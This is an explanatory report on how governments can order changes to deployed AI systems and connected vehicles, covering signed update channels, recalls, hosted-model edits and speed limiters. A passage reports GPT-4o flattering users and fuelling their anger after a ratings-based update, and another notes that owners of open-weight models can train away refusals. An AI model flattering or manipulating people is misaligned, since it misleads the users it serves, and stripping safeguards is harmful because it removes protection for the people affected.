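# Government power to order behaviour changes in deployed AI systems

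## How deployed AI systems are updated, and how governments can intervene

Governments can change what an AI system does after people have started using it, usually by legally requiring the company that makes it to send out the change. This works because most AI products stay connected to their makers. Cars download new driving software, phones download patches, and chatbots run on the maker's own computers. A deployed fleet is all the copies that one party can change together, whether they are in separate vehicles or in a data centre. The update channel is the technical route by which the maker changes them. A behaviour update changes what the system does or refuses to do, rather than its name, price or screen design.

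Regulators have long made carmakers recall faulty vehicles, and export law lets a state decide who may receive a technology. Remote updates are a newer way to carry out such orders. A recall used to require a letter to each owner and a trip to the workshop, but a maker with a working remote connection to its products can change every unit within days, sometimes hours. In June 2026, for example, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July with a new filter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a truce.

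### One update, from engineer to car

On 20 August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, released driving software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but when it used the new predictions, it misfired around school buses. American drivers must not pass a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. A Waymo car would stop, the software would classify it as blocking the bus, and the car would drive off again. Waymo gave the date of each later step in a public filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

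The first known event came on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a fix so that the software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue it as a hotfix, a release outside the normal schedule. The company then validated the new version, which for driving software usually involves running it on recorded and simulated scenes and comparing its choices with the old version's.

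Before a device accepts such a package, the maker has to sign it. Recall filings do not describe this step, but the method is standard. The maker runs the finished software *m* through a hash function *H*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, *h = H(m)*. It combines *h* with its signing key, a secret number *sk*, to produce a signature, *s = Sign(sk, h)*. Each device carries the matching public key, *pk*. When a package arrives, the device recomputes the fingerprint and installs the package only if *Verify(pk, H(m), s)* is true. If someone alters a single bit of *m*, the fingerprint changes and the check fails, and nobody without *sk* can make a new signature that passes. The check accepts any update that the holder of the signing key has signed, whether or not its contents are wise, lawful or safe.

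Real systems use several keys so that stealing one does not give a thief control of the whole fleet. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, has four signing roles. The targets key authenticates the software images, the snapshot key shows which images belong together, and the timestamp key shows whether there is anything new. The root key can replace any of the keys, including itself. The chipmaker Renesas describes two repositories in Uptane. The image repository holds every package the carmaker could send, signed with offline keys that would be hard for a remote intruder to reach. The director repository uses online keys to sign instructions for a vehicle to install a particular bundle now. Older designs forced carmakers to choose between tailoring updates to individual vehicles and staying secure after a break-in, according to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles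 with Uptane* (2017). However, some small control units in a car can check only a single signature, and Uptane's *Best Practices* acknowledges that these have no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key. The maker has to send them a new image containing new key data.

Waymo sent the hotfix to its 3,067 affected vehicles in increments between 5 and 17 November. In a staged rollout like this, a small share of the fleet gets the update first, and the maker widens the share if nothing goes wrong. Tesla's rollouts to privately owned cars can take longer. Its software version 2026.8.6 began to go out on 2 April 2026 and by 10 April had reached about 19.6% of the cars that the tracking service Tessie follows, according to Destination Charged's *Software version 2026.8.6 formalizes Tesla’s retreat from the Autopilot name* (2026). Staging limits how many vehicles a bad update can harm before somebody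 notices, but when the update is a safety fix, it also leaves the rest of the fleet with the fault in the meantime. Waymo received 12 citations over the school-bus behaviour, the last on 14 November, nine days into the rollout. The company did not state whether the car cited that day already had the fix.

Waymo owns its cars and could install the hotfix without asking anyone. Private owners normally have some say over when an update is installed, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with 'Hey Grok' and more* lists an auto-install option among that update's new features. In Europe, the basic rules for vehicles that accept software updates come from Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021). Before installation starts, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user what the update is for and which vehicle functions it changes. The vehicle must have enough power to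 complete the update, and if driving during installation might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive it.

The same regulation requires a vehicle to restore the previous version or go into a safe state after a failed or interrupted update. To make restoring possible, devices usually keep the old version until the new one has started properly. *Update Rollback*, a manual page from the device-software company Foundries.io, explains that when an application fails to start after an update, the update program puts the previous system image back, reboots the device into it, restarts the old applications and deletes what is left of the failed version.

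Automatic rollback of this kind catches an update that fails to run, but not one that runs normally and does the wrong thing, as Waymo's August release did. In that case the maker has to notice the behaviour and send out another update, either the old version or a corrected one.

Waymo's Safety Board did not take the legal step of deciding to conduct a recall until 2 December, two weeks after the last car had the fix, and there were no owners to notify. A behaviour update does not always need new software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, and the same day the company used weather controls and map edits to restrict where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the restriction that day. A permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.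 After its cars had driven into motorway construction zones, Waymo again restricted driving first, this time on motorways. It then updated the software on 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

### Models that stay on the maker's servers

Users of a hosted AI model send requests over the internet to the maker's servers. A change there reaches all of them without their installing anything, and they usually can't decline it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 at 500 million and acknowledged that a single default could not suit them all.

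The deepest change a maker can make to a model is to its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change, made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Engineers trained a new version with several adjustments at once, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They ran it through automated tests, had in-house experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users for comparison. Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, but the test results looked good, so OpenAI launched it. The company did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.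 OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The system prompt is the text of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Editing it is much faster than changing the weights, but small edits can have unintended effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April. Developers can also change a model's settings. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and it reversed that change on 7 April after complaints. The weights stayed the same throughout. According to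 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, these changes were hard to trace because each one affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. Users saw a vague general decline, which the company's own tests did not reproduce at first.

A regulator checking whether a company has changed a hosted model as ordered has no device to inspect. The regulator sees only the model's answers, which vary from one request to the next even when the model has not changed.

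A maker can also leave the model alone and change the rule-enforcing software around it, called the compliance layer. This layer includes classifiers, which are smaller models that sort requests or outputs into allowed and blocked. Engineers can add to the layer or tighten it without retraining the main model, so it is the obvious place to put a restriction that a government wants soon.

### Copies outside the channel

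All of this depends on the developer controlling the copies in use, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. It publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and each copy then runs on its owner's hardware. In November 2026, for example, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, an Alibaba model, on a laptop (Willison, 2026, list of recent articles). A government can order Alibaba to publish a better version or withdraw the file from its own site, but neither would change the copy on that laptop. The download also doesn't include any safeguards that run on the developer's servers. The copy keeps the refusals it learned in training, but its owner can remove them with further training.

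Devices that never connect are in a similar position. A drone without a data link keeps the software it had, and so does a car whose maker has gone bankrupt and shut down its servers. An owner can sometimes replace the software, and with it the public key that ties the device to its maker. A state can reach these copies only through inspection, seizure or penalties against whoever runs them. Cars are easier to inspect, because under Regulation No. 156 an inspector must be able to read the version of the safety-relevant software through the standard diagnostic port. No equivalent exists for a file on a private computer.

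### Five kinds of power

A corrective order is a government demand that a maker fix a stated fault in systems already in use, such as a recall. A built-in limit is a restriction that the law requires in every unit in advance, such as a speed governor. A live command is an official instruction that a fleet must obey within minutes, for a set place or time, such as an instruction to stay out of certain streets until a fire is out. A stop order is a government demand to suspend, slow or shut down a deployed system. Most regulation adds restrictions, but an order to remove safeguards is a demand that a maker weaken or drop one in its own system, such as a refusal to help with some category of work.

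| Power | Who writes the change | When the decision falls | How fast it takes effect | Whether anyone can undo it | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | The maker | After a fault has shown itself | Same day to about two weeks in Waymo's recalls; longer where owners must install | Yes, with another update | The regulator, and owners if the maker does not own the fleet |
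| Built-in limit | The maker, to a legal specification | Before sale or launch | As new units replace old ones, often over years | Only by changing the law, and then only in units that can still receive updates | Everyone, since the rule is public law |
| Live command | An official, in a format that the maker has built in advance | During the event | Minutes | It lapses when the time or place no longer applies | The operator; the public if the rules provide for it |
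| Stop order | Usually nobody: the maker cuts access or narrows use | During an emergency or a dispute | Hours for a hosted model | Yes, though users do not get the lost time back | Users notice at once, and may get the reason later |
| Order to remove safeguards | The maker | When the government wants the capability | Hours for a filter, much longer for retraining | The maker can restore the safeguard but cannot recall what got out meanwhile | Possibly only the maker |

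One episode can involve more than one type of intervention. The June 2026 controls worked as a stop order, but the filter that came with Fable 5's return looks much more like the result of a corrective order.

### Hard cases

Tesla's renaming of its driver-assistance features shows how easily a new label can be mistaken for new behaviour. On 16 December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because the cars cannot drive themselves. It gave Tesla 60 days to address the "Autopilot" name or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could comply without changing its cars by confirming that it had stopped using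 the name. Its other option was to confirm that the cars worked without active human monitoring, which would have required changing them.

Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot", and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV accepted this, according to its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The DMV's order had concerned marketing, but eleven days later Tesla's software version 2026.2.9 also renamed "Navigate on Autopilot" to "Navigate on Autosteer" on the car's own screen. The release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* (2026), state that the renaming "does not change the way your features behave". EVXL's *Tesla Renames Navigate on Autopilot and FSD Computer in Software Update 2026.2.9* (2026) links the new names to Tesla's dispute with the DMV. This is a plausible inference, but the DMV had already declared itself satisfied. Tesla Info's *Tesla Software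 Release 2026.2.9* lists the renaming in 31 countries, although the DMV's ruling applied only in California.

The fault lay in Tesla's advertising, so the renaming was not a behaviour update and the DMV's ruling was not a corrective order. But the same download did change how cars drive. In North America it added a speed profile called Mad Max, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes, and by default it no longer required drivers to press the brake pedal to confirm the start of self-driving. The DMV's ruling had not called for either change. The name itself may also matter to safety. The DMV held that false claims about what a car can do endanger lives, presumably because a driver who believes the name watches the road less closely. If so, a new name can make the roads safer by making drivers more attentive, even if the software stays the same.

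A law can limit what a product does even if the product can't be updated after sale. If a car's speed limiter is set at the factory and never receives updates, no official can later tighten it remotely, use it to stop a particular driver, or correct it if the chosen speed turns out to be wrong. If the limiter can receive updates, the maker, or a government that commands the maker, can change the limit the legislature originally chose in cars that people already own.

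Updates that companies describe as voluntary are harder to classify. Waymo filed the school-bus recall as voluntary. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it was under pressure to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA wanted more details by 20 January. Every car already had the fix by then, so the update looks like the company's own decision, even if the prospect of trouble may have hurried it. It would look different if officials had named the fault and attached a penalty to leaving it unfixed, as the DMV did with Tesla's dealer licence. A sales ban does not change the cars already on the road, but it threatens the maker's income, which pushes the maker to update them. An update made under such a threat is the product of a corrective order, even if the company describes it as voluntary.

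Some cases cannot be classified. If an official mentions a ban by phone, there is no written order to examine. A recall that starts voluntarily also does not stay entirely voluntary. When Waymo reported the flood problem with only an interim remedy, NHTSA replied in writing that the company had to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

### Who holds the key

That letter is typical of how states use the channel. NHTSA demanded a description of the remedy, and Waymo's engineers were to write, test and send the remedy itself. Regulation No. 156 works in the same way. A national authority audits the maker's system for managing updates but never receives a signing key. It issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, and it can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. The aim, according to Zastrow's (2021) slides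 for the carmaker Stellantis, is to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its original approval. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the maker's documents and interviews staff, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

When a government has to order a company to change its system, the company can contest the order. Tesla, for example, had until 14 February to appeal the DMV's ruling or ask a court to review it. A government with its own key could update the cars before any judge had heard of the change. Leaving updates to the company also keeps testing with the people who built the system and avoids creating a second place from which a thief could steal control of the fleet.

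The maker also decides how to comply, and its response can go well beyond what the order requires. The June 2026 controls covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The control a government would gain from a key depends on which key it is. If a vehicle's control units make the full set of Uptane checks, an agency with only the online director key could choose only among packages that the carmaker had already signed. It might push a fleet back to an older version, but it could not write a new behaviour. If it also had the offline image keys, it could install any software it liked.

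None of this protects users if the company never refuses a government demand. Users can hardly distinguish a company that carries out every demand within the hour from a government with its own key. Live commands come closest to direct government control, because the company builds the receiver in advance and the fleet then carries out each command within minutes. A company that objects to such commands has to do so while it is still designing the system.

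## Recalls carried out by software update

American carmakers formally start most vehicle recalls themselves. Federal law requires a maker that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA, notify owners and fix it free of charge. If the maker denies the defect, NHTSA can make its own finding after hearing the maker's side and order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court. Disputes rarely get that far, because makers usually file once they see that an investigation is likely to go against them. In a "voluntary" recall, then, the maker made the finding, but NHTSA may have been pressing for it for years.

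### From complaint to completion report

A Tesla recall over failing power steering went through the usual stages. In July 2023 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal step of an investigation, after 12 owners of 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars reported losing steering control. It interviewed owners, inspected a crashed car with Tesla and sent the company an information request, a list of questions it must answer by law. In a later Tesla case, the fine for missing the deadline to respond could have reached $135.8 million, according to NBC Connecticut. With Tesla's answers in the steering case, NHTSA's count rose to 2,388 complaints, 2,264 of them from the company's own data.

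In February 2024 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, the second and more technical stage of its investigation. Tesla recalled the cars about a year later, after finding that overstressed circuits on a circuit board could cut the power steering when the car came to a stop. Tesla told the agency that the recall was voluntary and "not in response to NHTSA's investigation". That is hard to accept, because the company had been answering NHTSA's questions about the same complaints since September 2023. Tesla has the same legal duty to fix the cars whether or not the recall was voluntary.

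The maker files a defect report that describes the affected vehicles, the fault, how the company found it and the remedy. It normally has 60 days to write to owners, but the law requires no letter about a car that the maker has already repaired. Tesla (2025) explained that it did not need to send letters about 25 cars because all of them had installed the software fix before the deadline. An owner may therefore never hear about a defect from the maker unless the update's release notes mention it.

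The maker then reports every quarter how many vehicles have the remedy. Tesla's steering update had reached 375,483 of 376,241 cars by the first report, in July 2025, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) gives a figure of 375,713, or 99.9%, for the following April. Another Tesla update, for software that could miss an unlatched bonnet, reached 99.3% of 1.85 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). Recalls that need a workshop visit fix a smaller share of cars. After six quarters Tesla had repaired 365 of 487 cars whose air bags might tear, about 75%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026). That recall is too small for a reliable comparison, but the gap is easy to explain, since someone has to bring the car in.

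The update saved time only at the end of the process. It took about a year and a half to find the steering fault and reach a recall, and NHTSA did not close its investigation until June 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA can also open a recall query to investigate whether a recall's remedy worked. The best-known one concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout. In an investigation that began in 2021, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It raised its concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings from 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars on 12 December. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the recall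 as filed "after discussions with NHTSA".

Tesla's five-part remedy included larger on-screen warnings on some models and stricter attention checks just after Autopilot starts and near traffic controls off the motorway. It also introduced a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, to protect them and other road users.

The remaining part dealt with what engineers call mode confusion. A driver who turned the wheel slightly could cancel Autosteer while leaving the cruise control on. If the driver did not notice, the car carried on at speed with nobody steering. Tesla added a setting that makes the same movement cancel both, and the car slows down sharply enough for the driver to notice. On cars already on the road, the setting was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu, and they could switch it off again, even while driving.

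On the same day in April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened the recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts them into three types. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. In six, the car lost control on a slippery road. In five, the driver accidentally overrode the steering, which cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running. The new setting should make that last type of crash impossible, so it was presumably off in all five cars.

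With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's test centre compared cars before and after Tesla's update and found no difference in when driver warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The test supports his criticism only for cars with a covered camera, and Tesla's monitoring may well have improved where the camera could see the driver.

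The 20 crashes do not settle whether the update helped. They are a count, and what matters is a rate. If *C* is the number of crashes with Autopilot on and *M* is the number of miles driven with it on, the useful figure is

*R = (C<sub>after</sub> / M<sub>after</sub>) ÷ (C<sub>before</sub> / M<sub>before</sub>)*

An *R* well below 1 would suggest that the remedy worked. In its letter, NHTSA asked for the missing Autopilot mileage by month before the recall and by week after it, with the weekly figures split between cars that had the update and cars that did not. The split is useful because a staged rollout is close to an experiment. For some weeks, cars with and without the update drove the same roads in the same weather, so one could compare them directly, with some allowance for differences between owners who install updates promptly and those who don't.

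Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its whole first response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024). NHTSA appears to have published no decision in the two and a half years since it opened the query. The update had reached 89.7% of the cars by May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Those percentages count every car that has the software, even if its owner never turned on the new setting.

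### A fix outside the recall system

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an evaluation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas, in which the cars slowed suddenly on an open road, typically by 10 to 20 mph. Complaints to the agency had risen from 99 to 314 in under two months. Tesla released updates that February and March to reduce the problem, and the case never became a recall. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

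The updates probably helped. But complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, and the published yearly figures start two years after the updates, so they don't show whether reports dropped when the new software arrived. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 largely because the hazard was low and nobody had crashed, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. In April, it had closed another Tesla case on similar grounds, about a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries in that case, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

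Updates outside a recall can make cars safer, but they leave much less of a public record because the maker files no defect report or completion figures. In the Autopilot query, NHTSA asked Tesla why two later updates, one to reduce skidding on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes, were not part of the recall. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system began with four crashes in poor visibility, and it also set out to examine what Tesla had changed, when and why. A maker can keep changing its software while the regulator investigates it.

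### Waymo's cars after the fix

Incidents involving Waymo's cars and school buses continued after a software fix that every car had received before the company filed the recall. Waymo told reporters that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, as Axios noted at the time. NHTSA had opened an evaluation that October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In November 2026 it replaced the evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

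The finding that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025. If NHTSA's count runs into the autumn of 2026, the period after the fix includes roughly nine months of school. Incidents could then have become about three-quarters less frequent and most of them would still fall after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total has not been made public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Citations are a poor measure, since police have to see the offence or get it on video. The first known incident involving the original fault, in September 2025, produced none.

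One of the later incidents shows that a fix can work and still leave the danger in place. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a human who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

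Waymo had recalled the cars because they moved off to avoid blocking a bus, but the car in Austin moved off because a person told it there was no reason to wait. A recall covers only the defect that the maker describes in its filing, so it does not protect a child crossing the road from a car that moves off for any other reason.

The motorway recall is a clearer failure. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put in place measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo stopped motorway driving again and wrote new software that gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. It began to resume motorway trips on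 25 June, as the last cars were receiving the update.

In the autumn three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company from the state's motorways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that there were no collisions. Here too the rate of incursions is missing, and the June software may have prevented many for each one that still happened. The DMV evidently considered the recurrence itself unacceptable.

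California could act quickly because driverless cars need a state permit, and the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's that in effect barred its cars from motorways. The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused motorway trips in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Days later the company filed two more recalls, covering how its cars handle closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic. The remedy for closed lanes was still in development, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

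### Approval before the update

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so a maker can send new driving software to a million cars without prior approval. NHTSA gets involved if something goes wrong. China requires regulators to approve updates related to autonomous driving before they go out. According to Insurance Journal, the rule is meant to stop carmakers from using updates to hide defects or avoid liability. A US maker that quietly corrects a fault might avoid a recall, at least until NHTSA asks about it.

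The rule did not stop Xiaomi from fixing its SU7 saloon remotely in September 2025. China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 cars whose motorway assistance might give too little warning in extreme situations, and Xiaomi released the update that Friday. It was the model's second software fix to be treated as a recall since its launch in 2024. In a fatal crash in March 2025, an SU7 hit a cement pole at 97 km/h seconds after the driver took over from the assistance system, and caught fire. Xiaomi said the system had warned of obstacles ahead.

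China tightened control again on 27 August 2026, when four ministries began a year of vehicle inspections. Once inspectors have sealed a test sample, the carmaker may not change the vehicle's technical parameters by remote update. Without that rule, a company could pass the test with one version of a car and sell another. Carmakers that break the rule can be removed from the catalogue of approved products or barred from filing new models, according to The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026).

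Under UN Regulation No. 156, a vehicle maker must assess before releasing an update whether it affects anything the authority approved when it first admitted the model. If it does, the maker must have the approval extended or get a new one. The maker can release any other update without asking. The state can therefore block updates that need approval, but the maker initially decides which ones do, subject to audits of how it makes those decisions.

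India plans to join this system. Its transport ministry published draft rules in June 2026 that would require carmakers to run an audited process for delivering and tracking updates. The rules would apply first to cars that can drive themselves at least part of the time, with deadlines of October 2026 for new models and April 2027 for existing ones. Other vehicles that accept remote updates would follow in 2028, and the rest of those with updatable software in October 2029 (Abidi, 2026, *India Drafts Mandatory Cybersecurity, Software-Update Rules for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*).

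Prior approval would probably not have stopped the ordinary update that caused Waymo's school-bus fault. Waymo's own engineers, who knew the software far better than any reviewer, released it without noticing the fault. Approval would also have delayed the repair. Waymo's hotfix took 18 days from the decision to the last car, and each week of review would have left the faulty version on the road for another week of school runs. China's rule makes more sense against a company that knows about a defect and wants to hide it. Even then, a regulator may not need a veto if makers have to report every safety-related update when they send it and provide mileage and crash figures afterwards.

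## Speed governors and other limits built into vehicles

A speed governor is a device or program that keeps a vehicle below a set speed or pressures the driver to stay below it. Like other built-in limits, it acts before something goes wrong, whereas a recall comes afterward.

Governors differ in how much control they leave to the driver. A warning-only system flashes, beeps or vibrates when the car goes too fast. A limiter with an override cuts engine power at the limit, but the driver can exceed it by pressing a button or pushing harder on the accelerator. A hard limit has no override. Volvo, for example, caps its cars at 112 mph, and many truck fleets set a lower cap. A fixed cap doesn't prevent speeding on slower roads, so a truck with a 65 mph governor can still do 65 on a street where the limit is 25. A location-based limit changes with the road, using a map in the vehicle or a signal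 from outside, and it can come with a warning, an override or neither. Engineers call a system that follows the posted limit intelligent speed assistance (ISA). It is "passive" if it only warns and "active" if it holds the vehicle back.

### How the vehicle knows the limit

A camera can read road signs, including temporary ones at roadworks that maps don't show yet. It fails when snow, leaves, fog or glare hides the sign, or when the limit is set by a sign without a number, such as one marking the edge of a town. A map gives a limit even where there is no sign. The car finds its position by satellite and looks up the road, so it gets the wrong limit if the map is out of date or the position is a few metres off. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) describes drivers in Virginia whose devices placed them on the wrong road, so a car on a 65 mph highway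 could get the 35 mph limit of the street beside it.

New York City's fleet managers had the same problem on stacked and parallel roads, and corrected the worst places by hand. If the device loses the satellite signal, it switches to a preset top speed or to no limit. This fallback does not help when the signal is present but wrong, because the device cannot detect the error.

Regulators have to decide how much error to accept. In the EU, a car passes if it identifies the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and at least 80% on each of three types of road. The test leaves out damaged or covered signs and bad weather, and the system may ignore limits that vary with the time of day, so cars will probably make more errors in everyday driving than the test allows.

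### The European rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory for new models from July 2022 and for all new cars sold from July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets carmakers choose between a warning and speed control. A flashing symbol and a short sound are enough to comply. The sound starts after six seconds if the car is just over the limit, or after three if it is 30% over, and must stop within five seconds to avoid annoying the driver.

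With speed control, the car must start cutting power within 1.5 seconds, and the driver must be able to override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The rule therefore changes the default but leaves the final decision about speed to the driver. Carmakers must report how much of the time or distance people drive with the system off, which should eventually show whether drivers leave it on.

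California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to require warning-only ISA in new cars from 2030, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the EU could go further than its present rule and bring in satellite-controlled limits as early as 2030.

### Limiters for repeat speeders

American states have concentrated on the worst drivers. The District of Columbia passed the first such law in February 2024, and Virginia became the first state to start a programme, on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program* defines an intelligent speed assistance device as one that limits a vehicle's speed according to the applicable speed limit. When the law passed, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that courts must order the device for anyone convicted of reckless driving at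 more than 100 mph, and that the state must offer it to some repeat offenders as an alternative to suspension or jail. Judges can also order it for street racing (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*).

The Virginia device can stop a car from accelerating but cannot brake it or turn off the engine. An override lets drivers exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car. Offenders must fit the device in every car they have permission to drive, and tampering can lead to jail. By November about 100 drivers had the device, and one had got into trouble for interfering with it. After the programme began, the state was still drafting standards for approving devices, monitoring offenders and protecting their privacy. The Virginia Register's *Notices of Intended Regulatory Action* invited comments until 26 August.

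In May 2026, New York's legislature authorised New York City to run a pilot requiring speed limiters for drivers with 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget*, 2026). The city will write to these drivers, and those who do not fit the device may lose their vehicle registration (Streetsblog NYC, *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's Stop Super Speeders Proposal*, 2026). The device stays in for at least a year, or two years after a second offence within ten years (Global NCAP, *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*). Because speed cameras identify the car, the limiter may also slow down other people who drive it, such as a spouse who has never had a ticket.

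Illinois set a much lower threshold of two offences in a year, according to Miletich's *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. Washington, New Mexico, Georgia and Maryland are also setting up programmes, and legislators in ten more states introduced bills this year. These schemes are too new to have crash results.

### The truck limiter that never arrived

In 2016 NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, proposed a fixed speed cap for vehicles over 26,000 pounds. Part of the industry, including the American Trucking Associations, had asked for one. The agencies considered caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph and estimated that a 65 mph cap would save between 63 and 214 lives a year.

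FMCSA and NHTSA dropped their plan to require speed limiters on trucks in July 2025. *Speed Limiting Devices; Withdrawal* (2025) cites a weak safety case and concerns about federal interference with state speed limits. The agencies' estimate of lives saved counted only crashes that would be less severe at lower speed. They had never worked out whether slower trucks would cause fewer crashes or more, for instance because cars ran into the back of them. They also argued that automatic emergency braking would prevent some of the same deaths. More than 15,000 of the 15,638 comments on a 2022 version included objections, many of them about the gap between truck and car speeds.

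The missing estimate was a real weakness, though the agencies had had nine years to produce it. Even with the rule withdrawn, recent heavy trucks have an engine computer that can limit their top speed. Many operators already use it to save fuel, so the rule would mainly have determined who chose the limit.

### Trials in city fleets

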